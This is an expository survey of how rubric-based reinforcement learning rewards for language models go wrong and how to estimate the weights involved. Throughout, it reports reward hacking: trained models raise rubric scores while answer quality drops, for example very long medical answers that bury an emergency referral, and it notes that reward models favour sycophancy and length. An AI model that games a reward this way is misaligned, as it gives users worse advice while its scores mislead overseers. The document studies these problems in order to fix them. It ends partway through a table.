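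The judges' instructions may have widened the gap, because the judges were to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the judges against human experts only on individual rubric criteria, not on the 1-to-7 ratings.

They repeated the ratings on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and found a smaller overall loss of 0.24 points. They link the weaker effects to HealthBench's better balance between presence and absence criteria. This balance cannot explain the ratings given without a rubric, because HealthBench's rubrics were not used in training. A more likely reason is that answers to these questions grew less, by a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.8.

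Each configuration had a single run, and none of the runs used a rubric with a different balance. As Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment therefore can't establish that the rubric's composition caused the losses. Establishing that would require changing only the reward.

### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports such an intervention, in which Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, was trained on medical rubrics and scored in two ways. Coverage, the score published work usually reports, is based on HealthBench's criteria for the particular question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is based on separate criteria that practising clinicians agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria assess whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral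 clearly.

Training on an ordinary weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop came early. In a retrained set of models, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. When the whole prompt was "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the answer not bury the referral.

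The paper attributes the problem to compensation between criteria. As in the ibuprofen example, a policy that misses the decisive point can make up the lost reward on other criteria, and the easiest criteria give it the most reward per unit of effort.

The proposed alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating the cause and deciding what to do next. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care, whatever else the answer contains.

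This changes the marginal incentive, meaning the extra reward for getting slightly better at one criterion. Let pᵢ be the probability that an answer meets criterion i, and assume for simplicity that the criteria pass or fail independently. Under a weighted sum, raising pᵢ earns the criterion's share of the total weight. Under the conjunctive reward it earns

(weight of the group ÷ total weight) × the product of pⱼ over the other criteria j in the group

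Suppose we group three items in the ibuprofen rubric: the blood pressure warning (weight 1.0), the safer painkiller (0.7), and the advice on when to ask a pharmacist (0.7). We leave plain language (0.3) on its own. Suppose also that the policy gives the warning in 20% of its responses, and the safer painkiller and the pharmacist advice in 80% each.

- Under the sum, one more percentage point on the warning adds 0.37 points to the expected reward, and one on the painkiller adds 0.26.
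- Under the conjunctive reward, the warning adds 0.57 points and the painkiller only 0.14.

The criterion that the policy neglects now earns four times as much reward as the one it already meets. In the effort model's terms, the reward weight now rises as the rest of the group improves, which no fixed set of weights can reproduce.

The next table compares the variants, each averaged over three training runs with different random seeds.

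| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so length alone did not cause the collapse. The one reweighting tested didn't help either. A penalty for moving away from the untrained model (a KL penalty) restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost.

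This is good causal evidence that the method of combination matters, since the criteria, the optimiser and the training questions all stayed the same. It is weaker evidence for the incentive formula, because a single overall rating did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave partial credit within each group. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore claims only that it helps to avoid scoring each criterion alone and adding up the results, not that strict conjunction is the better rule. The regrouping also changed the judge's task from giving one verdict per criterion to giving one per group, and a judge that considers several requirements together may simply notice more of what is wrong with an answer.

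ProRubric recovered 10.8 points, well under half of the loss, and its answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. Credit from different groups adds up, so longer answers still earn a higher reward.

### Falling scores inside a rising total

The losses described so far were on criteria that training did not use, but a dimension that the rubric measures can also decline. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found this in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* by splitting the training reward into parts. They trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics for general chat and sorted the criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety.

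The total reward kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated. Xia and colleagues looked separately at the conciseness criteria, which make up a third of that dimension's weight, and found that scores on them fell steadily. They also applied whitening, a statistical adjustment that removes from each dimension's score whatever the other scores predict. After this adjustment, both communication style and factual reliability trended downwards. The adjusted trends need careful interpretation, because an adjusted score can fall while the original score rises, if it rises by less than the other scores predict. This caveat doesn't apply to the conciseness scores, which fell without any adjustment.

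The dimensions that improved had much larger weights than the ones that stagnated or fell. This fits well with the effort model, in which the dimension with the lowest ratio of reward weight to principal weight falls short even if the rubric measures it. So a rubric with a line about conciseness can still produce long-winded answers if thirty other lines reward content.

Xia and colleagues respond by making answers compete on each dimension separately. In ordinary training, the algorithm adds up the rubric score of each of the eight answers to a question and compares the totals. Their method, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation, works as follows:

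1. For each answer, compute a separate score for every dimension that the question's rubric covers.
2. Subtract the average score of the eight answers on that dimension and divide by their standard deviation.
3. Average the results across dimensions with equal weight, and rescale them once more.

For example, suppose completeness has 80% of a rubric's weight and conciseness 20%, and scores on both have a standard deviation of 0.2. Answer A is 0.2 ahead on completeness, while answer B is 0.6 ahead on conciseness. After weighting, A's lead is worth 0.16 and B's is worth 0.12, so A wins. After normalisation, A leads by one standard deviation on completeness and B by three on conciseness, so B wins.

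The division in step 2 is essential. When Xia and colleagues averaged the dimension scores without it, the model scored 2.65 points lower on a chat benchmark than it did under the ordinary weighted total. They attribute this to dimensions whose scores vary widely. If a rubric has one criterion about style and ten about content, meeting the style criterion raises the style score by 1.0, while meeting one content criterion raises the content score by 0.1. An equal average then gives the style criterion ten times the weight of each content criterion.

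With normalisation, scores over the last third of training were higher than under the ordinary total on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Ordinary total | Normalised by dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.4 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.7 |

The total rubric reward rose just as fast under both methods, so the gain does not come from slower learning. The medical rubrics spread weight most evenly across dimensions and showed the smallest gain, which is consistent with the method working by correcting an imbalance. However, four benchmarks in three domains are limited evidence for this, and the scores have no error bars. Conciseness still declined, but by less. By the end of training, the average chat answer was 4,496 characters long, compared with 5,180 under the ordinary total.

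Giving each dimension equal influence is right only if the principal values them equally. How much influence a quality gets also depends on where the boundaries between dimensions fall. Splitting communication style into clarity and conciseness, for example, would double its total influence. Xia and colleagues note that they drew the boundaries by hand and that others might draw them differently.

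Rebalancing cannot recover a dimension that the rubric omits, and each question's rubric covered only two to five dimensions. Xia and colleagues therefore added a reward model trained on preferences between whole answers, after removing the part of its score that the rubric dimensions already predicted. This combination scored 79.6 on Arena-Hard. The preference model alone scored 77.1, almost ten points above the ordinary rubric reward, so the rubric contributed rather little. Arena-Hard is a favourable test for a preference model because it measures how often one answer beats another, which is close to what the model learns to predict. They tried the combination only on chat.

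### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used a simpler intervention, removing a random 30% or 50% of every rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. They removed the same criteria for every answer to a given question. They trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested them on new questions and new rubrics with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

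Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

Dropout left the peaks about the same and made the decline smaller. With half the criteria removed, the science score still fell by 16.4 points. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the 8-billion-parameter model's gains were 7.0 points on science and 2.0 on medicine. The gains varied by type of criterion. On science questions, the pass rate at step 600 rose from 41.9% to 55.9% for criteria that ask for a comparison, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% for those that ask for an example. On medical questions, the pass rate rose from 31.3% to 44.0% for attention to the user's context and barely changed for communication.

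The effort model does not explain these results. If every criterion is equally likely to be dropped, each keeps its average share of the reward, so the policy's effective weights should stay the same. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that before the algorithm's final rescaling, dropout changes only the overall size of the average training signal. Dropout also adds noise, especially where an answer's advantage depends on a single criterion. They suggest that a shortcut, such as a stock template that satisfies one generic criterion on every question, therefore no longer earns reliable credit, though they present this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism. If they are right, part of the damage comes from how policies find and repeat shortcuts during learning, which the effort model omits because it describes only the final division of effort.

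Variation between runs makes the smaller gains hard to trust. Nearly every configuration was run only once. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria removed, which scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in a second with the same settings. The model without dropout scored 23.2, so the second run showed no gain. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single score because, across three model sizes, two domains and two dropout rates, dropout did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other. The science gains are also larger than the medical ones, though nobody measured how much science runs vary.

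As an alternative, Yang and colleagues tested a reweighting method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers to a question differ most. It scored 27.0 on medicine, against 28.2 with no intervention. This is consistent with the improvement Xia and colleagues got by reducing the influence of widely varying scores, but a difference of 1.2 points between single runs is too small to rely on.

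### When a larger weight lowers the score

The effort model predicts that if the reward weight on one dimension goes up and the others go down, that dimension will get more effort and improve. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested this in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, using a task that software can score without a language model as judge.

The task was to turn a written description of a business process into a diagram in a standard notation. Thirty-eight automatic metrics fell into three dimensions: syntactic quality (whether the diagram follows the rules of the notation), pragmatic quality (whether it is simple enough to read) and semantic quality (whether it resembles a reference diagram for the same description). One set of rewards weighted the three equally. The others gave one dimension three times the weight of each of the rest.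 These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which had first learned from example diagrams:

| Reward | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic | Valid diagrams out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples only) | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Equal weights, second implementation | 0.869 | 0.923 | 0.592 | 101 |
| Syntactic × 3 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
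| Pragmatic × 3 | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Semantic × 3 | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |

Tripling the weight on either syntax or semantics lowered syntactic, semantic and pragmatic quality. Tripling the weight on pragmatics lowered pragmatic and syntactic quality. All of these differences from the first equal-weight run are statistically significant on the diagrams that both models completed. None of them can happen in the effort model, where a policy never reduces effort on a dimension in response to a rise in its relative reward.

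The larger Qwen 2.5 14B behaved more as predicted in one case. Tripling the pragmatic weight raised pragmatic quality by 0.023 and lowered syntactic quality by 0.079. Extra weight on syntax did not change syntactic quality, and extra weight on semantics slightly lowered semantic quality.

Rombach and colleagues conclude that equal weighting is the safest default, and that stressing one dimension can make a model collapse into a narrow range of poor outputs. But it is doubtful that the weights were responsible, because two runs with mathematically equivalent versions of the equal-weight reward differ by 0.057 on syntax. That difference is about as large as the syntactic loss they report for stressing pragmatics.

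The pattern also reverses when training starts from the original Llama model, without the example diagrams. Equal weights then gave 0.664, 0.885 and 0.546, almost exactly the scores of the collapsed run in the table, while tripling the semantic weight gave 0.867, 0.935 and 0.588. So a collapse can also happen under equal weights and be avoided with a lopsided reward. The statistical tests can't detect this because they measure variation between test items, not between training runs.

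The scores also cover only valid diagrams. Llama's semantic run produced just 38, which may well be the easier cases. The study suggests that changing a dimension's weight does not reliably change its score, at least in short training runs on small models. It does not establish that equal weights are better.

### Domains with little or no loss

Most of these experiments use medicine, which may be an unusually bad case. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate models for four domains with a weighted sum and found that appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

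The paper relates these differences to the kind of criteria in each domain. Medical rubrics often give credit for just mentioning something, while a science rubric may require deriving a particular quantity, which a policy can't do by mentioning a term. This explains why hollow additions did the most harm in medicine. It is still unclear why writing improved, although the paper suggests that writing models may work new material into the text instead of appending it.

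The effort model defines loss relative to an ideal allocation, so scores can improve after training without contradicting it. This also means that before-and-after scores can rarely refute the model. A stricter test, which none of these experiments ran, would vary the reward weights over several values, with several runs at each, and check whether every dimension moves in the predicted direction.

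The choice of judge can determine whether a model appears to have got better or worse. For the same four domains, two judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. In writing, both overwhelmingly preferred the trained model. In medicine, both preferred the untrained one, in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90.3%. Using three seeds cannot resolve this disagreement, because the judges differ on what counts as a better answer.

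The same kind of disagreement can appear in benchmarks. On ResearchQA, which aims for broad coverage, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with a weighted sum scored 62.9 and the ProRubric model scored 61.1. The test rewarded the kind of extra material that made the medical answers worse.

All the policies in these comparisons had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than deployed frontier models. A larger model might lose less quality, because it can add material with fewer mistakes. But it might also learn more quickly what the judge overvalues. The dimension-by-dimension results do not favour either guess.

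## Estimating how much each dimension matters to the principal

The principal's weights determine whether the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained got better or worse, and nobody can compute the distortion index without them. Wang and Huang suggest getting the weights from expert elicitation or user studies but do not describe a procedure. Decision analysts, economists and statisticians have developed several procedures for this.

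### A weight is a rate of exchange

A principal weight is the rate at which the principal would trade one dimension for another, so it needs units. "Accuracy is twice as important as readability" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much accuracy is being compared with how much readability.

Suppose we measure the accuracy of the ibuprofen answer by its number of incorrect claims, and its readability by the school grade a reader needs to follow it. The principal thinks removing one incorrect claim is worth as much as making the text four grades easier. If we count one grade as 1 unit of value, the two dimensions compare as follows.

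| Range of the answers under comparison | Value of going from worst to best accuracy | Value of going from worst to best readability | Accuracy ÷ readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 incorrect claims, grades 6 to 14 | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 0 to 1 incorrect claims, grades 6 to 14 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The principal's values are the same in both rows, but accuracy matters more for the first set of answers and readability matters more for the second.

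The distortion index compares the principal weight with the reward weight, so both have to use the same unit. If one is per incorrect claim and the other is per full range of five claims, their ratio is wrong by a factor of five. When the principal's objective isn't a simple sum, Wang and Huang replace the weight with the local slope, which is the value of a small improvement at the quality level the policy has reached. So it makes sense to ask the principal about the range of quality that the policy produces.

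### Swing weighting

Swing weighting builds the range into the question. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a UK government guide updated in 2024, recommends it for comparing policy options. For written answers, it would go like this:

1. For each dimension, pick the worst and best realistic answers and describe both concretely.
2. Ask the principal which of these swings from worst to best matters most, and give it 100 points.
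3. Ask how much each other swing matters compared with that one. A swing that matters half as much gets 50.
4. Divide each dimension's points by the size of its range to get a weight per unit.

If the principal gives 100 points to reducing incorrect claims from five to none, and 40 to lowering the grade from 14 to 6, the weights are 20 points per claim and 5 per grade, the same four-to-one rate as before.

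According to the UK guide, nobody should derive weights from importance alone. Its example is a family choosing a car. Safety is important, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it hardly helps the family choose between them. This advice needs some care in reward design because even if today's answers are all equally safe, and the swing is therefore small, training may produce answers that are much less safe. The weight per unit carries over to the new range if value is roughly linear, but the raw swing points do not.

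People also tend to give weight to things they want only as a means to something else. *Multi-criteria analysis* (Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues, 2009), a manual for the UK government, recommends asking "why do you care about that?" until there is nothing more to say. A principal who values safety disclaimers probably wants to protect patients from harm, but the medical model added many disclaimers without giving safer advice.

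Small changes in weights can change which option wins. In the guide's worked example, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others by 5 points each, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. Errors in the scores can also change the result. An earlier table in the guide gives C a score of 40 instead of 80 on one criterion, and with that score A wins under both sets of weights.

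### Pairwise comparison

Some people find it hard to put numbers on a whole list of dimensions. With the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, they compare two at a time. Each entry aᵢⱼ in a table A records how many times as important dimension i is as dimension j, and aⱼᵢ is its reciprocal. If the answers are perfectly consistent, each entry equals the ratio of two weights, wᵢ/wⱼ. Real answers rarely are, so the method uses the principal eigenvector of A as the weights. This is the vector w that solves Aw = λ_max·w for the largest possible λ_max.

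Suppose a principal says that accuracy is twice as important as completeness, completeness twice as important as readability, and accuracy twice as important as readability. The first two answers imply that accuracy is four times as important as readability, which contradicts the third. The leading eigenvector of the matrix of these comparisons gives compromise weights of 0.49 for accuracy, 0.31 for completeness and 0.20 for readability.

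With K dimensions, λ_max equals K when the answers are consistent and is larger otherwise. Saaty's consistency index, (λ_max − K)/(K − 1), is 0.027 here. If the principal's answers had instead formed a cycle, with readability rated twice as important as accuracy, the index would be 0.25. Dividing the index by its average for random tables of the same size gives the consistency ratio, and a high ratio is a reason to ask the principal again.

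*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) automates this for rubrics. For every prompt, a language model compares each pair of criteria in both orders. If it picks the same criterion both times, that criterion counts as α times as important as the other, where α is fixed. Otherwise the two count as equally important. When the consistency ratio is too high, the model repeats the comparisons, given its earlier answers and reasons.

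On six benchmarks that label one of two answers as better, these weights picked that answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. Asking a model for all the weights at once helped less, and on two benchmarks did worse than equal weights. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with these weights also did better, winning 37.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that adjusts for length, against 33.8% with equal weights and 30.1% before training. The comparison may somewhat overstate the method's advantage, since Yang, Pan and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark.

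These weights are much less suitable for a distortion index, which depends on their size as well as their order. Benchmark accuracy stayed about the same for every α of 2 or more, but in the three-dimension example, the weight on accuracy is 2.5 times the weight on readability when α is 2, and 8.5 times when α is 5. Higher benchmark accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the weights are the right size. The weights also reflect a language model's judgments of importance, not the principal's, and Yang, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in fields such as healthcare. They suggest adding comparisons by experts.

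Asking which criterion is "more important" also leaves out how much each one would improve. This matters little for pass-or-fail criteria, which can only improve from fail to pass. For graded dimensions, the question should specify the two improvements being compared.

### Choices between described answers

Economists and market researchers often infer weights from choices, in what they call discrete-choice or conjoint experiments. The researcher picks a few levels for each dimension, constructs pairs of options in which the levels vary independently, and asks people to choose one option from each pair. A logit model then gives the probability of choosing option A over option B:

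P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …))

Here dᵢ is A's advantage over B on dimension i, and βᵢ is the weight to estimate. Fitting the model means finding the βs that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose the fitted β is 1.2 for each incorrect claim avoided and 0.3 for each grade of easier reading. People would then choose an answer with one fewer incorrect claim 77% of the time, other things being equal. If that answer were also four grades harder to read, they would choose it 50% of the time, so avoiding one incorrect claim is again worth four grades of easier reading. Only the ratio of the βs measures what people value, because all the βs shrink by the same factor when people choose more carelessly, even if their values haven't changed.

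The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the score written out as a sum. Researchers can fit it to ordinary preference data, but in such data long answers also tend to be more complete and more confident, which makes the effects of these qualities hard to separate, and raters have to find the errors themselves. In a choice experiment, the researcher varies these qualities independently and can tell people that an answer contains two incorrect claims. This makes the task somewhat artificial, because people may react more strongly to a label saying "incorrect" than they would to the consequences of the error.

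### Regression on overall judgments

Often a principal already has answers with an overall rating and a score on each dimension. Regressing the rating on the scores gives a coefficient for each dimension, which can be used as an estimate of its principal weight. (Regressing the reward on the scores can likewise recover the reward weights.) The estimates of the principal weights can be badly wrong in several ways.

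**Noisy measurement.** Random error in a dimension's score shrinks its coefficient, and if the dimensions are correlated, the regression attributes part of that dimension's effect to another. Suppose accuracy and readability both have a true weight of 1, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If the accuracy score contains noise with a variance of 1 and the readability score contains none, the regression converges on 0.43 for accuracy and 1.29 for readability. Readability then looks three times as valuable as accuracy because it is easier to measure, and collecting more data won't correct this.

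**Correlated dimensions.** When two dimensions are correlated, few answers are good on one and bad on the other, so the estimated coefficients are unstable even if the scores have no noise. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimate is about five times what it would be with no correlation.

According to *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026), scores from language models tend to be skewed and bunched together, which makes regression weights hard to trust. The paper instead weights each criterion by how well it separates groups of texts in the data. This may be useful for scoring, but a criterion can separate texts well without mattering to the principal.

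Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that a linear regression can reverse the importance of two dimensions even when the data contain no noise. This can happen when the true value isn't a weighted sum of the dimensions and the sample is unbalanced. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if it is both accurate and complete, and 0 otherwise, so the two dimensions matter equally. A sample has 30 answers that are only accurate, 10 that are only complete, and 10 that are both. Fitting a weighted sum without a constant gives 0.14 for accuracy and 0.43 for completeness, because the sample has 30 worthless answers that are accurate but only 10 that are complete.

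Kitch and Shah's remedy assumes only that a better score on any criterion never lowers the overall judgment. Their algorithm fits a function with this property, penalises it for departing from a linear function, and chooses the penalty using held-out data. In simulations where the worst criterion determines overall value, linear regression had 1.2 times the algorithm's error with 50 samples and over 13 times with 1,000. On hotel reviews, the algorithm cut a proxy for the estimation error by up to 69%, although the gain was modest relative to the noise in the ratings. Because the algorithm produces a function rather than a list of weights, a dimension's weight has to come from the function's slope in that dimension near the policy's current quality, as Wang and Huang's index also requires for a non-linear objective.

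**Raters who cannot see the dimension.** If raters don't notice invented dosages, the coefficient on invented dosages will be close to zero no matter how much the raters care about them. A better formula can't fix this because the ratings don't contain the information, though real outcomes may. For example, a clinic could record whether patients went on to take a safe painkiller and regress that on the dimension scores, ideally after giving each patient one of several answers at random.

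### Correcting for noise with an instrument

Observing outcomes does not remove the noise in the dimension scores. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2024) addresses this for Holmstrom and Milgrom's kind of problem, in which a principal doesn't know how much each task contributes to the outcome. The principal can't see the agent's effort on each task, only the benefit, y, and a noisy but unbiased signal of that effort, x. Ordinary regression of y on x fails for the reason given above.

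An instrumental variable is something that moves with the true effort but not with the measurement error. Zuo uses two. The first is the contract itself. If the principal varies the payment for each task, effort changes in response, while the errors in measuring it do not. Put the contracts in the rows of a matrix B, the signals in X and the benefits in Y. The estimate of the weights is then

θ̂ = (BᵀX)⁻¹BᵀY

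If the contracts vary enough, the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations. For a language model, the contract would be the reward weights. Applying the method would mean training many versions of the model under different weights and recording how useful each one was. Few developers could afford that for more than a handful of dimensions.

A second measurement of the same effort is an instrument that is easier to obtain. It replaces B in the formula. In the accuracy and readability example, a second accuracy score with independent errors would bring both estimates back to 1. Zuo's examples include students who sit the same test twice.

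The errors in the two scores must be independent, and two language models acting as judges may not meet that condition. If both overlook mistakes in confident prose, their scores share the same errors and the correction fails. Pairing a judge with a fact-checker working from sources would be better than pairing two judges. No instrument helps if the overall rating comes from people who missed the mistakes.

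### What preference ratings leave out

Raters miss errors often enough for this to be a practical concern. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 outputs for ten types of error and another group rate their overall quality. They then regressed the quality ratings on the errors using the lasso, which shrinks small coefficients to zero. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request had much smaller weights.

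A second experiment suggests that the raters often failed to notice factual errors, rather than simply not minding them. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively, and checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, though those answers contained fewer. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, but this alone doesn't show which caused which.

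The regression gave no weight to four error types, including harmful content. Each occurred in under 1% of outputs, so there was very little data for estimating their effects. A principal who used these coefficients as weights would conclude that harm doesn't matter.

Having raters score each dimension separately only partly solves the problem. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to a different question, the raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the question. Their poor overall impression of the answer seems to have affected how they scored each dimension.

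The models in that study are old, but newer work finds similar distortions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models favoured structured answers in 89.5% of comparisons and verbose ones in 60.1%, and traces such biases to imbalances in the human choices used to train them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that length confounds human preferences and that annotators reward sycophancy. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's chatbot comparison project, cautions that users may favour longer and more confident answers over cautious ones with equally good information.

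By contrast, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence, and that preferred answers were only slightly longer on average. A small bias in the data can still matter because training may amplify it, as happened with length in earlier work that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites.

Principal weights therefore can't be estimated from the preference data that trained the reward model, even though those data are the most convenient source. The raters' blind spots are in the data and in the reward learned from them. If both sets of weights come from the same choices, the ratio r/w will be close to 1 on every dimension, and the distortion index will show no distortion however many errors the raters missed.

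### Thresholds

Some dimensions don't trade off against others at all. A principal may consider an answer worthless if it omits a dangerous drug interaction, however readable it is, and see no benefit in mentioning the interaction twice. The weight is then enormous at one threshold and zero almost everywhere else, so an average slope is inaccurate in both places. Such thresholds are common in moral judgments. In a study of kidney allocation that Kitch and Shah cite, 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

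One approach is to treat the threshold as a constraint. In the UK guide, analysts discard any option that fails a minimum standard before they consider trade-offs. For a model, the principal would first set the minimum, then assign weights using only answers that meet it. The constrained dimension has no weight to divide by, so it has no distortion index and needs separate attention.

One can also measure the failure rate instead of the quality of a single answer. If a dangerous omission is fifty times as bad as an ordinary incorrect claim, then cutting the rate of such omissions by one percentage point is worth as much as removing an average of half an incorrect claim per answer. This turns the threshold back into an ordinary weight, provided the principal is willing to say how many incorrect claims equal one dangerous omission. Some principals will refuse, and a constraint describes their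 preferences more accurately.

### Weights that change with the prompt

Conciseness matters more to someone asking about a baby's fever than to someone who wants a literature review, so averaging weights over prompts can hide serious distortion. Suppose honesty about uncertainty has a principal weight of 5.5 on the tenth of prompts where a wrong decision is dangerous, and 0.5 on the rest. The average is 1, so a reward weight of 1 on every prompt looks perfectly calibrated. At λ = 0.5, however, the distortion index is 0.59 on the dangerous prompts and 1.5 on the others, so the policy neglects honesty on the prompts where it matters most.

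Yang, Pan and colleagues avoid this by computing new weights for each prompt, which is feasible because they use a language model to do it. With human experts, sorting prompts into a few classes and eliciting weights for each class is more realistic. Kitch and Shah did something similar with the hotel reviews, fitting separate functions for business trips, couples and families.

### Principals who disagree

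The principal is often an organisation, and its members may want different things. Kitch and Shah examined this in peer review for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They estimated how reviewers as a community combine scores for soundness, presentation and contribution into an overall rating. They then compared each reviewer's overall rating with the one the community's method would give. Under a simplified model of the review process, nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer combined the scores in the community's way.

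A pooled estimate is useful for spotting unusual raters, but it can fail to match any actual principal's preferences. If patients give completeness a weight of 0.2 and clinicians give it 0.8, a reward weight of 0.5 matches the average but gives completeness too much weight for patients and too little for clinicians. It is better to estimate each group's weights separately before combining them.

The UK guide has the group discuss its differences first, since some of them come from misunderstandings about what a criterion means. The group then records any remaining disagreement and reruns the analysis under each set of weights. If the dimensions rank in much the same order of risk each time, the group can leave the disagreement unresolved. If the order changes, someone with the authority has to decide whose weights the model should serve, a decision that surveying more people can't replace.

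## Estimating what an open reward model rewards

Calculating the distortion index also requires the reward weights. An employer rarely knows exactly how a performance measure responds to each kind of effort, but a developer who has a reward model's parameters can compute how its score responds to its input. Wang and Huang therefore suggest obtaining each reward weight, or its local equivalent ∂R/∂qᵢ, by automatic differentiation, a standard software technique for calculating how much a network's output changes when any number inside the network changes slightly.

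The trouble is that no number inside the network is qᵢ. A reward model receives the prompt and answer as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each one into a vector, and passes the vectors through a few dozen layers. Differentiation gives the slope of the score with respect to any of these vectors, but not with respect to accuracy, because accuracy is not an input. Someone first has to specify how the vectors change when an answer becomes more accurate. The chain rule then gives

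∂R/∂qᵢ ≈ ∇ₕR · (change in h per unit of qᵢ)

where h is the network's internal state at some layer and ∇ₕR is the gradient of the score there. Software computes the first factor exactly. The second has to come from examples.

### Directions from pairs of answers

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents an open-source library for examining reward models, which gets the second factor from counterfactual pairs, meaning two answers that differ, as nearly as possible, in one dimension only. It works as follows:

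1. Run both answers through the reward model and record the internal state at the last token, h₊ for the answer with more of the quality and h₋ for the other.
2. Average the differences h₊ − h₋ over all pairs. Call the result δ.
3. Divide δ by its length to get a direction, v = δ/|δ|.
4. Compare v with the reward head, the final layer that turns the internal state into a score, R = u·h + b. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between them, (v·u)/|u|.
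5. Add αv to the internal state for several values of α between −2 and 2, and fit a line to the changes in the score. The slope is a check on whether moving in this direction really raises the score.

A reward weight depends on both the alignment and how far a real improvement moves the internal state. At the last layer, the average score difference within the pairs is |u| × alignment × |δ|. Suppose |u| is 3. If removing one incorrect claim moves the state by 2 units with an alignment of 0.3, it adds 1.8 points. If making the text four grades easier moves the state by 6 units with an alignment of 0.15, it adds 2.7 points. The principal in the previous section valued these two improvements equally, so this reward model gives readability too much weight relative to correctness, even though readability has half the alignment.

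Examining the model's internals at the last layer adds little to what the scores already show. Apart from a normalisation step before the reward head, the product above is the average difference between the two answers' scores, which anyone can find by scoring them. The internals are more useful for finding out why the scores differ, for example whether two dimensions share a direction.

### Concept alignments in two reward models

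Nadaf applied the method to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which has a single score, and ArmoRM, which combines 19. Both have 8 billion parameters. These are the results for six concepts:

| Concept | Skywork alignment | Skywork slope | ArmoRM alignment | ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
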